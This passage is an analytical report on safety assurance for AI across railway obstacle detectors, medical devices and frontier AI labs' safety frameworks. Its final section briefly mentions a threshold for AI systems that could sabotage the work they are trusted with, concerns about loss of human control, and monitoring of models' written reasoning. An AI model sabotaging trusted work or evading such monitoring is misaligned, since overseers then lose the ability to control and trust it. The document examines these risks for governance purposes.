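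The choice of figure could decide whether the detector gets approval. A detector that prevents 31 out of 100 collisions is good enough if the standard is the driver's record of collisions, but falls far short if the standard is the driver's error rate. Comparing the detector and the driver on the same encounters and counting the collisions would be fairer, but this requires data on what drivers can see and how fast they react. A German working group is preparing a specification on human driving performance, DIN SPEC 91516, which may help.

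Even good data would not settle how to weigh different kinds of mistakes. Deutsche Bahn planned a "shadow experiment" in which the ARGO robot and a maintenance worker inspect the same trains at the same time. Suppose there are 100 defects and each misses five, but not the same five. The robot is more dangerous if it misses torn cables while the worker misses dents. Walter and Hegemann suggest that defects only the robot finds might offset the ones it misses, perhaps only among functions with the same integrity level. They leave the rule to future research. An obstacle detector that sees better than a driver at night but overlooks people in wheelchairs would raise the same problem, and the public would find it much harder to accept.

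### Estimating the risk explicitly

The remaining option is explicit risk estimation. According to Thomas and Conrad, Braband and colleagues used it in 2023 to set objectives for selected automated driving functions, ranging from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. Building on that work, the German research project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, so the detector may miss at most one obstacle in 100.

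These objectives differ widely. For rarely needed functions, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 sets the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 at a 1% probability of failure on demand, while SIL 3 requires less than 0.1%. Thomas and Conrad acknowledge that the published analyses partly diverge. An explicit estimate makes the assumptions visible, but analysts can still choose different assumptions.

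The 1% target has the advantage of being testable. By the 3/n rule, detecting 300 obstacles without a miss would support it with 95% confidence. A 0.1% target would take 3,000 obstacles, also without a miss. But the test obstacles must resemble those the train will meet, which is difficult to arrange. Real people are rarely on the track, and nobody can put them there for a test, so the developer has to use dummies or computer-generated scenes.

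A single network may also be unable to meet the target. Thomas and Conrad expect the assurance available for one component to support only a low integrity level. They suggest pairing the network with a conventional checker, combining several dissimilar networks, or comparing the network's output with maps. As with BMW's three sensors, these combinations help much less if one condition, such as fog, can make every component fail at once.

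### The 22 concerns of safe.trAIn

The safe.trAIn project, funded by the German economics ministry, tried to build the argument that this third route requires. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), by two Siemens engineers, describes the result. The project started with a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", AI-specific problems that could make a system less safe. It then looked for evidence that the developer had dealt with each one.

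| Concerns | Evidence proposed |
|---|---|
| Biased data; inaccurate labels; insufficient representation; poor splitting into training and test data | Data quality measurements, some of which need expert judgement |
| Over- or underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness | Training curves, performance analyses, explainability evaluations and robustness tests |
| Poorly planned performance requirements; insufficient documentation; untrustworthy data sources; poor understanding of the data; poor model design | Reviews and documents |
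| Inadequate operational design domain | A defined process for writing and maintaining it |
| Too little transparency | Records of the whole life cycle and a user manual |
| Integration problems | Established practice for safety-critical software |
| Hardware problems | Tests of speed on the actual hardware |
| Problems with operational data | Field tests, or running the detector without control of the train |
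| Concept drift (a change in what the correct answers are) | None, because the project judged it irrelevant |
| Synthetic data; corner cases; uncertainty; data drift | Mitigation not demonstrated |

The project had an answer for 17 concerns, dismissed one and left four open. It dismissed concept drift because the obstacles would not change much, and Zeller and Schnitzer note that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. However, the things people leave on railway tracks could change considerably in the decades that a train is in service.

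### From a concern to a pass or fail

"Lack of robustness" is too vague to test. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) show how the project breaks such a concern down into goals and then into "verifiable requirements", statements that an assessor can judge true or false. Their example is a track detector, a network that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. They measure its performance by the overlap between the marked area and the actual track area, averaged over many images.

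One goal for addressing inaccurate labels is a sound labelling process. If one person labels only the metal rails while another labels the whole track bed, the network learns from contradictory examples. The developer must therefore write guidelines and test whether the labelling staff know them. People must also check more than x% of the labels. To measure the effect of wrong labels, the developer trains the same network once on accurate labels and once on deliberately damaged ones, and checks that the difference in performance stays below a threshold ε.

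For computer-generated images, the project has two requirements. The first compares performance P on real and synthetic data:

|P(real) − P(synthetic)| ≤ ε

If the average overlap is 0.90 on real images and 0.88 on synthetic ones, the detector passes with ε = 0.03 and fails with ε = 0.01. The network could still process the two kinds of image differently even when the averages are similar, so the second requirement limits the difference in neuron activity between them.

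To count as robust, the detector must reach a minimum performance under each of several conditions, including bad weather, poor light, dust on the lens and partly hidden objects. The project excluded deliberate attacks with manipulated images, arguing that an attempt was very unlikely. EN 50716 lists such attacks among its four unsolved problems. A goal-based approach allows such exclusions, but the result then depends on whether the assessor finds the reason convincing.

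Schnitzer and colleagues leave the values of x, ε and the minimum performance to a team of safety, AI and railway experts. They warn that fixed thresholds could create false confidence because it is often unclear how a component's score affects the safety of the train. They also say that dealing with all the concerns gives no estimate of the probability of harm. This is a serious limitation, because the risk estimate requires a detector that misses at most 1% of obstacles, and dealing with the concerns does not show that the detector meets that limit. The developer still needs to test it directly against representative obstacles.

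### The evidence pipeline

Every retrained network needs new evidence, so safe.trAIn adapted MLOps, the practice of automating the development, testing and operation of machine learning models. Its version combines the railway development process with a machine learning life cycle based partly on AMLAS, and assigns every verifiable requirement to a phase. Software tools automate many of the measurements and produce evidence for the safety case, which the engineers revise as they go. An independent assessor examines the case before the train enters service, and the operator then monitors the train.

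This makes retraining less work, since a computer can repeat hundreds of robustness tests overnight. But an expert still has to interpret some measurements, such as the three-dimensional histograms that one data quality tool produces. The pipeline also can't carry out the reviews that address concerns such as poor model design, although it can generate part of the paperwork. A developer in a hurry may be tempted to repeat the automatic checks and reuse the old reviews.

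### The four open concerns

Zeller and Schnitzer could not demonstrate that the project had mitigated four of its concerns, for different reasons.

- **Synthetic data:** researchers can measure the gap between real and computer-generated images, and the project wrote a theoretical argument for handling it. But Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates the absence of the problem.
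- **Corner cases:** the developer needs a method for finding the rare, difficult situations within the operational design domain, and a reliable way for the train to recognise a scene unlike its training data. The project had no sufficient method.
- **Uncertainty:** the developer would have to show that it had dealt with several kinds of uncertainty and could monitor them in operation. The project did not address this.
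- **Data drift:** the train needs a monitor that notices when conditions change or performance falls. Methods exist, but the project did not apply them.

No available technique could close the first two gaps, but the other two remain only because the work is unfinished. An assessor can therefore ask for a drift monitor, but can't reasonably ask for a method that nobody has invented.

The gap in synthetic data also undermines the 1% target. If most of the 300 test obstacles are computer-generated, and nobody can show that the network performs the same on them as on real ones, a perfect score is weak evidence that it will detect real people on the track. A developer could run more staged tests with dummies, or limit the train's speed until there is better evidence.

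A developer who only filled in the tables of EN 50716 would have recorded one technique as "not recommended" and given a reason. The safe.trAIn argument is more useful because an assessor can see which parts lack support. But it shows only the gaps that somebody listed, and Zeller and Schnitzer say such lists do not claim to be complete. The project also produced only an example safety case, limited to certain functions. A company that needs approval to sell trains has a stronger motive than the project did to describe an open concern as closed.

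### New Zealand's goal-based railways

Such an argument also needs a regulator who can judge it, and New Zealand's experience suggests that developing one takes years. *A Rail Tale* (Ballantyne, 2017) describes that experience from inside the Transport Agency, which regulated the railways. The old system was prescriptive. After five workers of the private operator Tranz Rail died within seven months, a ministerial inquiry in 2000 found 1,000 to 2,000 safety documents and about 100,000 drawings, which it judged unmanageable.

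The Railways Act 2005 replaced this with a general duty on operators to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their activities do not kill or seriously injure anyone. To get a licence, an operator needs a safety case that the regulator has approved.

Deaths and serious injuries fell significantly after the inquiry and the Act, but Ballantyne warns that an absence of accidents does not prove safety. The regulator made little use of the safety cases and instead audited activities mechanically across all operators. In effect, it applied a goal-based law as if it were prescriptive. An independent review in 2013 made 18 observations and described the arrangements for the regulator as "less than an acceptable standard".

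Reviewers recommended more staff, a wider range of skills, more analysis and a higher position for the regulator within the agency. Ballantyne thinks changing attitudes was harder. Regulatory staff had to stop approving individual safety measures and instead judge whether the operator's argument was convincing. They now use site visits to gather evidence about an operator's competence, and concentrate on the largest risks.

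Small operators struggled too. About 100 organisations hold licences, and some are groups of hobbyists who run museum trains. Many wanted the New Zealand agency to tell them exactly what to do. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority gave in to similar requests and supplied templates for simple equipment. The New Zealand agency decided to simplify its requirements but not provide detailed templates, because it thought a safety case has value only if it contains the operator's own argument.

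Ballantyne says that the regulator needs broad expertise more than deep expertise, and should resist using its technical knowledge to check whether the operator chose the right safety measures. This is reasonable for a safety case about how a company manages its trains, but it would be risky for an obstacle detector. A reviewer who doesn't understand neural networks may accept a tidy argument whose threshold for synthetic images is meaningless. Somebody with deep knowledge still has to examine the detector, whether they work for the regulator or for an independent assessor.

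### Rail guidance in 2026

British regulators are also relying on existing law. On 29 May 2026 the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) published its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026*. Railway PRO reports in *The UK is laying the groundwork for AI in the rail sector* that ORR will apply its current frameworks according to results, without new rules for a specific technology. ORR also plans to update its guidance on British rail safety regulations and on the common safety method, Railway News reports in *ORR Launches Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026 UK Railways*. ORR promised in *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail* (2026) to clarify the safety risks of AI and its expectations by the end of September. The guidance would be most useful to developers of obstacle detectors if it specified what counts as a fair comparison with a human driver.

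Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board has produced a more specific document, *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Its principles should help designers build AI systems that support the performance and decisions of railway staff. They are relevant to a system that warns a driver, but do not set how reliable a detector must be when there is no driver.

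The code-of-practice route therefore remains unavailable. In October, the survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) found no standardised certification pathway for deep learning in rail and called this a major barrier. A month earlier, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had called for standards that would lead to clear and exhaustive requirements. A standards committee could already write some of these requirements, such as one to test labelling staff on their guidelines. To write requirements for corner cases, it would first need a method that safe.trAIn could not find.

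## How do medical device rules combine argument and prescription?

By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, Europe's railways still have no agreed way to approve even one obstacle detector. Part of the reason for the difference is that 78% of the devices are for radiology, where software usually advises a doctor who can overrule it. Device makers also have a route to market that depends mainly on how closely a new product resembles an old one.

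### Managing risk and writing software

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, and compares each risk with acceptance criteria it set beforehand. It then reduces the unacceptable risks, checks that the safeguards work, and weighs the overall residual risk against the medical benefit. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting information and revising the analysis.

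If software that looks for bleeding in brain CT scans misses a bleed, the patient could die. ISO 14971 prescribes the order in which the developer considers safeguards. A safer design comes first, such as a model trained on more small bleeds. Protective measures come next, such as rejecting blurred scans, and warnings to the radiologist come last. But the standard sets no maximum number of missed bleeds, so the developer has to justify its own limit.

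IEC 62304, which covers the software process, sorts software into class A (no injury possible), class B (non-serious injury) and class C (serious injury or death). Every class needs a plan, requirements and records of changes. Class B adds an architecture and tests of how the parts work together, and class C adds a detailed design for each software unit. Unlike ISO 26262, IEC 62304 has no table of recommended techniques, such as branch coverage, for each class. Neural network developers therefore avoid some meaningless tests, but the standard also sets no requirements for training data.

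| Layer | What the manufacturer supplies | Argument or list? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | A file linking hazards to safeguards and remaining risks | A fixed process, plus an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| IEC 62304 | Plans, requirements, designs and test records | Mostly listed documents |
| FDA 510(k) clearance | A comparison with a device already on the market, plus tests | An argument from similarity, with listed tests for many device types |
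| FDA premarket approval | Evidence that the device itself is safe and effective | An argument from the device's own evidence, usually clinical |
| EU conformity assessment | Technical documentation and a clinical evaluation | Listed documents, plus an argument from clinical evidence |

### Routes to market

Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of American law, the manufacturer picks a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market, and shows that the new one is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety. About 99% of the more than 155,000 devices the FDA has authorised since 1976 took this route, according to *Beyond the 510(k)*. It resembles the "reference system" option for European railways, except that device makers nearly always have a predicate to compare with.

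*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the predicate also determines the new device's product class and its "special controls", the requirements that the FDA has written for that class. These can include specific performance tests, so a manufacturer that argues from similarity must also meet a prescriptive list.

A moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, and once authorised it can serve as a predicate for others. High-risk devices normally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, counted 903 AI devices up to August 2024, of which 877 used the 510(k) route, 22 used De Novo and only 2 had premarket approval.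 The 510(k) route is attractive partly because it is faster. For devices authorised in 2024, the median 510(k) review took 151 days and the median De Novo review 372, as Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) report in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

In the EU, a manufacturer must show that its device meets the general safety and performance requirements of the Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body, an organisation designated by a government, reviews the documentation and the clinical evaluation. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this review. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Standards bodies are drafting similar standards for the EU AI Act. Windecker and colleagues note that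 Europe has no public list of AI devices like the FDA's, which is one reason the studies of recalls come mostly from the United States.

### The infusion pump experiment

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a controlled rate. From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, including deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen were Class I recalls, the category for defects with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Manufacturers reported the cause of some problems as "unknown", but later analysis traced many of them to the pumps' design.

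In April 2010 the FDA proposed that manufacturers include an assurance case, another name for a safety case, in their 510(k) submissions. It wanted them to connect the design to the safeguards and explain why those were appropriate. In its final guidance of December 2014, the FDA recommends this format but does not require it.

The guidance names four hazards that every case should address: delivery errors, the wrong drug, contamination and physical injury. Eight tables then suggest causes, which range from kinked tubes to pets tampering with the pump. The manufacturer still has to look for others, so the tables work much like the prompts in UL 4600. One entry concerns a key that registers twice when a nurse presses it once, which could turn 5 millilitres an hour into 55. A manufacturer might argue (the details are invented):

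- Claim: a key that registers twice does not cause the pump to deliver the wrong dose.
  - Argument: the software ignores a second signal within a tenth of a second, and the nurse has to confirm the rate before the pump starts.
    - Evidence: tests of the software with worn keypads.
    - Evidence: a trial of whether nurses notice a wrong rate on the confirmation screen.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to justify limits like the tenth of a second. It recommends a separate "confidence case" arguing that the hazard analysis is complete, and its reviewers compare the manufacturer's arguments with reports from pumps in use. If hospitals keep reporting tenfold overdoses, the claim about the key needs to be re-examined, however well argued it is.

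In August 2010, Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported the FDA's view that manufacturers' early cases had not been particularly successful. Richard Chapman, who headed the branch that reviewed the pumps, also said that preparing them was slowing submissions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*. FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Safety Assurance Case* (2017) estimates that the paperwork takes only 112 hours per case, on top of design work that manufacturers already had to do.

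Between April 2010 and August 2012, the FDA ran a pilot of assurance cases with 30 infusion pump submissions. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but more pumps gained clearance, fewer manufacturers withdrew their submissions, and the FDA's review time did not change significantly. This suggests that assurance cases helped manufacturers finish the process. But more clearances benefit patients only if the pumps are safe, and the FDA reports no effect on recalls or injuries.

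Recall counts also don't show whether assurance cases made patients safer. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* covers 2001 to 2017 and finds that recalls peaked in 2013, with 53% of the total falling between 2012 and 2015. Pumps recalled in 2013 may have reached the market long before anyone wrote an assurance case. The FDA also began inspecting all 20 registered manufacturers in November 2011, which could have revealed old defects. No comparison of recalls or injuries between pumps with and without assurance cases has emerged, so the effect of the cases on safety is unknown.

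### Approving a model update in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for a developer who wants to retrain a model several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance, as part of the original submission. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 version in August 2025. It applies to the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

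A plan has three parts, which Vecchione lists in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the planned modifications; the methods for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact. For the brain-scan software, a plan could work as follows (all the figures are invented).

1. **Planned change:** the company will retrain the model with scans from a make of scanner that was missing from the original data. The software will still look for the same condition in the same kinds of patient.
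2. **Test protocol:** the company sets aside 1,000 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. Of these, 400 show bleeding, including 100 from the new scanner. Three specialists label every scan independently.
3. **Acceptance limits:** sensitivity, the share of bleeds that the model finds, must be at least 90% at the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. The model must also find at least 85 of the 100 bleeds from the new scanner, and correctly clear at least 88% of the scans without bleeding.
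4. **Impact assessment:** the company explains what could go wrong, such as worse results on the old scanners or more false alarms, and how the tests would reveal it.

Suppose the retrained model finds 372 of the 400 bleeds, or 93%. With p as the measured sensitivity and n as the number of scans with bleeding, the lower end of the interval is about

p − 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.93 − 1.96√(0.93 × 0.07/400) ≈ 0.905

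so the model passes the overall sensitivity limit. But it finds only 82 of the 100 bleeds from the new scanner and therefore fails, although it found 290 of the other 300. The company can't release this version under the plan, so it records the failure and keeps the old model in service.

The company can retrain the model and try again. But if it keeps testing on the same 1,000 scans, a version may eventually pass by luck, so a good protocol would call for fresh scans. The company can't lower the limit from 85 to 80 or add skull fracture detection without a new submission, because the FDA authorised neither change.

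In effect, the developer writes a small prescriptive standard for its own product. It must first convince the FDA that the tests and limits are good enough, and then follow them like a checklist. This works better for diagnostic software than for driverless cars, which have the mileage problem, because a computer can process 1,000 scans overnight. The checklist still covers only the problems somebody foresaw. In this example, nothing on it would reveal that radiologists had begun to trust the software too much and stopped looking for bleeds themselves.

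Manufacturers have been slow to use these plans. Almarie and colleagues found one in the public summaries of only 28 (16.7%) of the 168 machine learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024.

Two other FDA documents cover what a manufacturer should submit. Guidance from June 2023 recommends more software documentation for higher-risk devices. A draft from January 2025 addresses the whole life of AI devices, from design and data to monitoring in use. Like all FDA guidance, these are recommendations.

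### Recalls and clinical evidence

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%) by the end of August 2024. The recall rate was higher for devices whose public FDA documents did not report a clinical study.

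| Clinical study in the public documents | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None conducted | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices with a clinical study were recalled about a third as often as those without, but this may partly reflect which devices include hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with hardware and only 2.1% of those that are software alone, and a scanner can overheat or physically break. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren, Zheng and colleagues estimate that a typical radiology device has a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it has a clinical study and 4.9% if it doesn't. The plausible ranges, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, overlap almost completely.

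Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) report a stronger link in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices (6.3%). The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware, so their figure may overstate the effect of validation.

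The timing of the recalls is harder to explain away. Of the 182 recall events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Many problems therefore appeared soon after the devices entered clinical use, as we would expect if testing before clearance was too narrow.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of whether the AI works. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) found that only a few recalls up to that point might have affected the AI components. A hospital can easily tell that a device has stopped working, but may never learn that software missed a small tumour. Recall rates also can't show which route to market is safer, because full premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) studied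 28,556 devices of all kinds and found that those with full approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices.

The clinical evidence is thin. Of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study in Windecker and colleagues' sample, only 12 (2.4%) had a randomised one, and the public documents didn't describe the study's design for about half of the 505. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of their 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only 3 to an evaluation of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. They found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed a trial that a university registered later. Some devices may not need a trial of this kind. For software that measures the volume of a heart chamber, showing that it is as accurate as a specialist may be enough. The case for a trial is much stronger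 when software changes who gets treatment.

### Can weak evidence pass from one device to the next?

*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traces 98 radiology devices that detect, diagnose or triage disease back to their predicates, the earlier devices to which their makers claimed equivalence. In 2018 the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, which looks for bone fractures, through the De Novo route. The FDA then cleared Transpara, which looks for breast lesions on mammograms, with OsteoDetect as its predicate, and Transpara became a predicate for later breast and prostate cancer software. In another chain, the predicate for software that detects coronary artery disease was software for breast ultrasound.

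The FDA can place a fracture detector and another company's breast cancer detector in one class and ask for the same kinds of test, because both mark suspicious areas on an image to help a doctor. Clearance doesn't assume that a good fracture detector is evidence that the new program can find breast cancer, so the new device still needs results of its own. Mainly, the standard of proof carries over from the earlier device, called the predicate. If the FDA accepted a small study of old scans for the predicate, the next company has little reason to offer more.

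Performance could also drift. Suppose the FDA accepts a device as equivalent if its sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points below its predicate's. If the original finds 94% of lesions and each successor uses the full allowance, the fifth successor finds only 84%, even though each device passed its comparison. A fixed minimum for the whole class, or a comparison with the best device on the market, would prevent this. There is no sign that AI devices have drifted this far, but outsiders would have trouble checking. Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 reported both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that a device correctly clears).

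New devices also rely on predicates with short track records. In the 2024 group, the median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. In Ren, Zheng and colleagues' sample, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, so some new devices will have relied on predicates whose faults had not yet been found.

The best evidence that devices tend to share their predicates' problems comes from medical devices in general. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44.1%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall, which the rules allow. Devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall later. Some may have inherited a design fault, but others may belong to a risky product line or come from a manufacturer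 with poor quality control, in which case a different predicate would not have helped.

The FDA holds test results that it doesn't publish, so a strange predicate doesn't prove that a review was weak. But a doctor can learn very little about how well the breast software works from the fact that it is "substantially equivalent" to such a predicate, whereas a safety case would at least have to include a claim about breast cancer.

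### Clinical safety cases in England

England requires a safety case for health software. According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, the DCB0129 standard is legally binding on developers, and DCB0160 on the organisations that adopt the product, such as hospitals. Both require a risk assessment. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must also keep clinical safety documents and appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer.

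The main documents are a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The plan and the log are prescribed paperwork, while in the report the developer argues that the product is safe enough to use. As with ISO 14971, the developer follows a fixed process but has to justify the result.

Unlike ISO 14971 and the FDA's clearance process, DCB0160 requires the hospital to assess the product in its own setting. The developer of the brain-scan software can show that it finds 93% of bleeds, but only the hospital knows whether anyone reads the alerts overnight and whether its scanners match those in the test data. It is sensible to give the hospital some of the responsibility. In Ren, Zheng and colleagues' study, the most common type of problem that manufacturers of recalled AI devices faced was with how people used a device. But a small hospital may have nobody who can judge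 a neural network, and will then have to rely on the developer's argument.

The National Health Service is reviewing both standards to account for AI, connected systems and new ways of sharing data. SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, reports that the review included 11 focus groups with manufacturers, healthcare providers and clinical safety officers between January and July 2025. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

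We can't infer from the legal duty how many developers and hospitals comply. NHS England checks some products centrally, and its *Clinical Safety* describes how its safety group reviews the plan, the report and the hazard log before authorising a release. When a hospital buys software that hasn't had such a check, compliance depends largely on whether the hospital asks for the safety case and has someone with time to read it.

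## Are frontier AI safety frameworks goal-based?

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly write their own rules for the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. Anthropic published the first of these frontier safety frameworks in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Most of the frameworks are goal-based in form, because they describe an outcome and leave the method open. But a voluntary framework usually gives nobody outside the company the power to reject its safety argument, as the Civil Aviation Authority could under SW01.

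### One model's path through OpenAI's framework

A frontier AI safety framework ties a company's safeguards to what its models can do. The company describes a dangerous capability, called a capability threshold, and tests new models to see whether they have reached it. If a model has, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before releasing it or, at higher thresholds, while still developing it.

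The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each kind of risk. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches "Critical", the safeguards must also cover its development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

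Astra, a model from 2026, went through this process for cybersecurity. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. It also announced more secure research environments and wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing.

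By 1 September, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company has placed at this level and sets out stronger safeguards for its release.

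Crossing the threshold therefore raised the standard that the safeguards had to meet but did not stop the release, and OpenAI judged whether the safeguards met that standard. An auditor could confirm that the tests took place and that the internal group made a recommendation, but could not check "sufficiently" against a number. Constantin reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework in August, after Astra had come close to the threshold. A rewrite may well improve the rules, but an air traffic company could not have revised SW01 halfway through an approval.

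### A threshold that no released model had crossed

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI systems that could sabotage the work they are trusted with. The fourth, for automated research, is the hardest to apply. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

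A doubling here means two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and get 3 times as much out of each unit, so "effective" computing grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the pace, it would grow 9² = 81-fold in a year. Doubling the pace of progress is a much bigger change than doubling every researcher's productivity.

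Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI, but AI research tools keep it at 9-fold. The tools have doubled the pace, since 3² = 9, but the overall rate has not risen. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue instead of accelerating. That reasoning is defensible, but applying the threshold still requires someone to estimate the baseline and decide how much of any change came from AI.

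On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". According to the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the safety documentation is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the company's research is heading.

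The difference affects whether Anthropic must get an external review. Its policy requires one when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. If only future models cross it, the requirement may not yet apply, although the evaluator METR has reviewed the company's August report anyway. A plain rule requiring external review of every heavily redacted risk report would have avoided the question.

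Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy requires a delay only in certain competitive situations and otherwise lets the company decide whether to pause, so outsiders can't tell from the text alone whether the policy required this pause.

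### Why Anthropic dropped its lists of controls

The first version of Anthropic's policy was much more prescriptive. It defined "AI Safety Levels" with specific lists of controls. It also called for new tests every three months and a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level.

In a review after the first year, Anthropic admitted several lapses. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as taking several answers and keeping the best. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic said nobody could yet predict with confidence. Because of the three-month deadline, teams also spent time on frequent testing when they could have been improving the tests.

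The October 2024 revision extended the interval to six months and removed the fixed buffer. The earlier rule seems to have been more precise than the science behind it. But because the policy specified when tests were due, everyone could see that one was three days late. That would not have been possible if the policy had promised only "adequate" testing.

Until early 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a firm condition for deploying a model. Under the May 2025 version, the model's abilities had to be far enough below the thresholds, or the required safeguards had to be in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The goal-based language now appears in the recommendations. At each threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that, for example, small teams will not become significantly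 more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

The company's firmer promises concern procedure:

- It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and explains there whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.
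- It shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees.
- The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.
- About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe.

In the National Academies' terms, these are mostly duties to manage risk, like those in safety case regulation, but with no regulator. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and an independent trust must also approve. This is a sensible precaution, because the reasoning has the same flaw as a chain of predicate medical devices. Each developer can point to the others, so the risk they all accept can rise.

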